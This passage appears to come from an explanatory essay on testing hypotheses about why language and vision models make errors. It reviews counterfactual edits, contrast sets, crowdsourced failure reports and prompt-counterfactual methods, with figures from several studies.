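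Edits can also have side effects. For example, a language model that rewrites a text to change its sentiment may also correct typos (*RATE*, 2024). If the model is equally likely to correct typos whichever way it changes the sentiment, the effect cancels out when researchers average over many examples. For the same reason, one person or program should make both the edit that tests the explanation and the unrelated edit.

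### Testing a suspected cause on every example

An explanation of an error may apply to a whole class of inputs. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues built a tool for testing such explanations, described in *Errudite* (2019). They tried it on BiDAF, a 2016 question-answering model that selects its answer from a passage. One question asks who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*. The passage says that John Debney made an arrangement in 1996 and Murray Gold made one in 2005, but BiDAF chose Debney. A natural explanation is that the model was looking for a person's name and the wrong one distracted it. Four of the ten specialists who tried the tool independently suggested a similar explanation for answers that were numbers.

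The user must define the suspected cause precisely, and the tool then applies that definition to every example, including those the model got right. Wu and colleagues searched for questions where the right answer was a name, date, number or similar item, the passage contained others of the same type (distractors), and the model had wrongly chosen one of them. They found 192 such errors, or 5.7% of the total. Someone who looked only at these errors would probably conclude that the distractors had caused them.

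Distractors do not seem to have made the questions much harder for BiDAF. Its answer was exactly right for 68% of all questions, for 80% of those whose answer was an item of this sort, and for 79% of those whose passage also contained a possible distractor. Comparing passages with and without distractors would have been clearer, because the 80% includes both. The specialists who had believed that distractors explained the errors rejected or revised that explanation after grouping questions in a similar way.

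Wu and colleagues then tested the cause by replacing the wrong answer in each of the 192 passages with the symbol "#". BiDAF switched to the right answer in 91 cases. In 56 it chose a different wrong answer, almost always of the same type. In the other 45 it selected the same place in the text even though the distractor was gone, so something else must have caused that choice. Wu and colleagues conclude that distractors usually don't mislead BiDAF but contribute to many of the errors in this group.

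Comparison with an unrelated edit would make the evidence stronger. Deleting the model's wrong answer from the passage forces it to choose another, and the right answer may have been its second choice regardless of what caused the error. Deleting a different name from the same passage would have shown how often the model's answer becomes correct after any deletion.

The same study found that experts can agree on the wording of an explanation without agreeing on what it covers. Wu and colleagues asked the ten specialists to reproduce a category from an earlier published analysis of BiDAF, which contained errors where the model got the boundaries of the answer slightly wrong. The specialists rated their accuracy at 4.8 out of 5 on average, but their versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. One person allowed the answer to be off by up to two words or symbols at each end,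 while another required a high overlap with the right answer. An explanation such as "the model got the boundary slightly wrong" cannot be tested until someone specifies how large an error counts as slight.

### Edits that change the right answer

The test of "laid waste" keeps the right answer the same and checks whether the model's answer changes. A tester can also change the right answer and check whether the model's answer changes with it. In the earlier leaflet example, the tester thought the model had relied only on "six hours" appearing in both sentences. Changing "four tablets" to "two tablets" in the hypothesis makes entailment the right label. If the tester is right, the model will answer "entailment" both before and after the change, and only the second answer will be correct.

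Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used edits of this kind on ten existing datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well made small changes to its test examples that usually changed the right answer. They avoided consulting a model while editing, so that the edits would not be biased towards one model. A contrast set consists of the edited versions of one example. Unlike a contrast pair made to test an explanation of an error, it need not isolate a proposed cause.

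Every model did worse on the edited examples, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The researchers tested themselves on four datasets and did only 0.4 to 6.8 points worse, so the edits had not simply made the examples much harder. The table covers four datasets with one edited version per example. Its last column, the product of the first two results, estimates how often a model would get both versions right if its errors on them were unrelated.

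| Task | Original right | Edited version right | Both right | Both right if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 79% |
| Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% | 77% |
| Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7% | 32.5% | 17.6% | 16% |
| Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% | 30% |

The last row supports a specific explanation of the model's error. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Gardner and colleagues think the model relied largely on the words up to "with" and ignored what came after. Such a model would tend to get one version right and the other wrong, which fits the low figure of 17.3%. The other three rows don't show this pattern.

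Researchers' suspicions about models can also be mostly wrong. The edits to the film reviews and the statements about claims targeted features that experts considered important to those tasks, but the models got both versions right more than three-quarters of the time. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the models already handled these features fairly well. An expert who had blamed typical errors on these features would have needed another explanation. The models all date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores are now of historical interest.

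Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can reveal a weakness but cannot prove its absence, because nobody can try every possible edit. The same limit applies when a tester uses edits to check an explanation of an error. If the model changes its answer accordingly when four tablets become two, it did not rely only on "six hours" in that pair, but it may still do so in others.

This sort of editing took one to three minutes per example for most of the ten datasets, although the sentences in the last row of the table took about 15 minutes. At one to three minutes each, two edits for each of 200 reasons from Adversarial NLI would take about 7 to 20 hours. Those edits should be enough to estimate how often writers guess correctly about the model, if somebody has kept the model. For the later rounds, the record would also have to show which copy of the model the writer had fooled.

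### Reports from people who use the model

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) had ordinary people suggest causes for a model's errors and left developers to test them. They showed Mechanical Turk workers pictures that a model had got wrong and asked for a sentence about each. One model detected whether a person in a photo wore glasses. Its mistakes were obvious, so the workers had to say why it had made them, and they suggested causes such as rimless glasses or reflections. The other model wrote captions, and the workers had to say how a caption was wrong, for example by naming an object that was not in the picture.

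Readers can check the reports about captions by looking at the picture, but the reports about glasses offer explanations of the model's errors, which need testing. The researchers collected 163 reports about glasses and 55 about captions. They paid $1 for every three reports, or about 33 cents each, which is cheap compared with expert analysis.

Cabrera and colleagues identify two reasons why even many matching reports are not enough. First, the reports cover only failures. If 30 reports mention thin frames but the model has seen 3,000 people with thin frames, it failed on 1% of them, which is the average error rate for a model that is 99% accurate. Second, people may name the wrong feature. Workers may blame clear frames when the real problem is that everyone in those photos wore their glasses low on the face.

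The researchers' software, Deblinder, groups reports that use similar words, and a developer turns a group into a hypothesis, such as that the model misses clear frames. To test whether the model fails more often on clear frames, the developer collects new photos of people wearing them and measures its accuracy. To test whether the clear frames cause the failures, the developer darkens them in an existing photo and runs the model again. Deblinder shows how many of these edits changed the model's answer as expected, but not how many unrelated edits also changed it.

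Ten people with machine learning experience tried the software on the reports about glasses, each making and testing two or three hypotheses. Cabrera and colleagues report that the participants found consistent failures with supporting evidence, and that retraining the model on more pictures from the groups they identified improved it. The improvement shows that the reports pointed to useful groups of pictures. It is weaker evidence that people had named the right causes, because new photos of clear glasses would probably include some worn low on the face, and these could improve the model whichever feature caused the errors.

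Cabrera and colleagues also found that the method suits only tasks where users understand the input and can see the model's output. For instance, someone turned down for a loan may see the decision but not the data behind it.

### Searching a prompt for the cause

A program can look for the cause of an output without a person suggesting one first. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) describes a method for models that may answer the same prompt differently each time. The program generates many replies to a prompt, and a classifier marks those with a certain property, such as toxicity. The program then replaces one word of the prompt with underscores and generates a new set of replies. If the share with the property falls below a chosen threshold, that word counts as an explanation. The program can also replace several words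 or whole sentences.

Goethals and colleagues tested this on two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. For toxicity, they generated 100 replies per version of each prompt and set the threshold at 5%. The program could return up to five explanations of the behaviour for each prompt, and it averaged 5.0 for LLaMA and 4.4 for OLMo. Most of the explanations were single words.

LLaMA gave 100 replies to a prompt about a news site's call to fly the Confederate flag, and 9 of them were toxic. Covering "Under", "Bannon", "call", "published" or "high" reduced this to two or fewer. In a separate test of political slant, covering the word "to" in a headline reduced right-leaning replies from OLMo from eight in ten to one in ten. The word "to" is unlikely to have made the model lean right. Covering a word damages the sentence around it, and that damage alone may change the reply. If an unrelated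 edit would have worked nearly as well, these explanations would score low on the test described earlier.

Some of the explanations may also be due to chance. OLMo gave 6 toxic replies in 100 to the prompt about the flag. If its true rate was 6%, a second set of 100 replies to the unchanged prompt would fall below the threshold about 28% of the time. Covering some words reduced the count to zero or one, which is less likely to be due to chance, but running the unchanged prompt several times would be a useful check.

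Goethals and colleagues then tested whether the explanations could help a red team write new prompts. They picked five words at random from the explanations and had a language model write a prompt containing them. For comparison, they did the same with words from the prompts that had most often produced toxic replies.

| Source of the prompts | Average toxicity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
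| Original dataset | 0.6% | 7.7% |
| Words from the worst prompts | 2.3% | 13.6% |
| Words from the explanations | 3.0% | 15.7% |

The standard deviations are much larger than the averages, which is normal when a few results are toxic and nearly all the others are not. Such data require a large sample. If the last two rows are each based on 100 independent prompts, the 0.7-point difference between them has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The explanations may have helped, but this experiment cannot show that they were a better source of words than the worst prompts. Even the difference between the explanations and the original dataset is only about one and a half standard errors.

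The evidence is better for political slant. OLMo's replies were right-leaning 49.8% of the time for 100 new headlines containing many of the words most often found in explanations, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. When the researchers replaced those words with synonyms, the figure fell from 49.8% to 31.4%. This test resembles the one for "laid waste", and the result was very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers did not also try replacing other words, so some of the drop may have come from rewording the headlines.

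An experiment on story prompts shows how much difference an unrelated edit can make. The original prompts had an average score of 0.39 for negative sentiment. Paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered this to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. Random paraphrasing therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement. The comparison slightly understates the advantage of using the explanations, because in about a third of cases the random sentences included one that an explanation had named. Even so, a study that tested only the named sentences would have greatly overstated how well the explanations identified the cause.

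If a model behaves the same way whatever the prompt contains, the program will find no explanation. Goethals and colleagues see this as informative too, because it suggests that the cause lies in the model and not in the wording. Similarly, if an NLI model leans towards neutral on nearly everything, its errors would persist whichever phrase the tester replaced.

### Explanations and edits by language models

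Language models can also propose causes and test them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that collects a model's replies to many prompts, picks out unexpected behaviour, and edits the prompts to find out what the behaviour depends on. In earlier studies, researchers mostly planted a hint in the prompt and checked whether an explanation mentioned it, so they knew the cause in advance, but it was always of the same narrow kind. CHIVE can work on real users' conversations, where the causes are more varied, and has produced thousands of explanations. Researchers can judge an explanation by whether it helps predict how the model will answer related prompts.

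CHIVE's explanations cover only the model's behaviour, not what happens inside the model or which training data produced the behaviour. The same limit would be sensible for human testers, because "the model answers neutral when the hypothesis describes a killing with an idiom" is easier to test than "the model does not recognise the phrase".

To locate the fault inside the system, a tester needs to do more than edit the wording. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) divides a language model's work into stages: splitting the text into pieces called tokens, turning these into numbers, calculating a score for each possible next token, and choosing one. People often blame a mistake in counting letters on the first stage, because the model receives tokens and not letters, but the same mistake could also come from the calculation or from the way the system chose the next token. The paper treats the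 explanation as a hypothesis, which a tester can check by changing one stage, keeping the others the same, and seeing whether the error goes away.

Having models write the edits would save time, but current models often get them wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested whether six models could alter clinical cases just enough to change the right answer. Only 228 of the 900 attempts were valid. MedGemma, a medical model, succeeded in roughly 65% of its attempts, while the other five models together succeeded in about 17% of theirs. In 57% of the invalid attempts, the change was medically reasonable but did not alter the answer. Another 26% altered more of the case than necessary. If a tester used these edits without checking them, a model that correctly kept its answer might appear to have failed.

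Comparing a model's edits with edits written by people does not solve this problem. *LIBERTy* (2026) argues that people and language models edit in much the same way, by making the smallest change that seems to alter the concept in question. Models therefore do well in these comparisons, but both sets of edits may reflect the editor's assumptions about what matters. The paper instead uses texts generated by a known process, so that researchers can change one cause in that process and see the effect.

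Testers rarely know the process behind an ordinary sentence, but they can vary their edits. Replacing "laid waste to" with "killed" removes the idiom but also brings the hypothesis closer in meaning to "assassination". A tester who already believes the idiom was the problem could easily overlook the second change. Trying another idiom for killing, such as "did away with", would help separate the two effects, because a model that had trouble only with the words "laid waste" should get the new version right.
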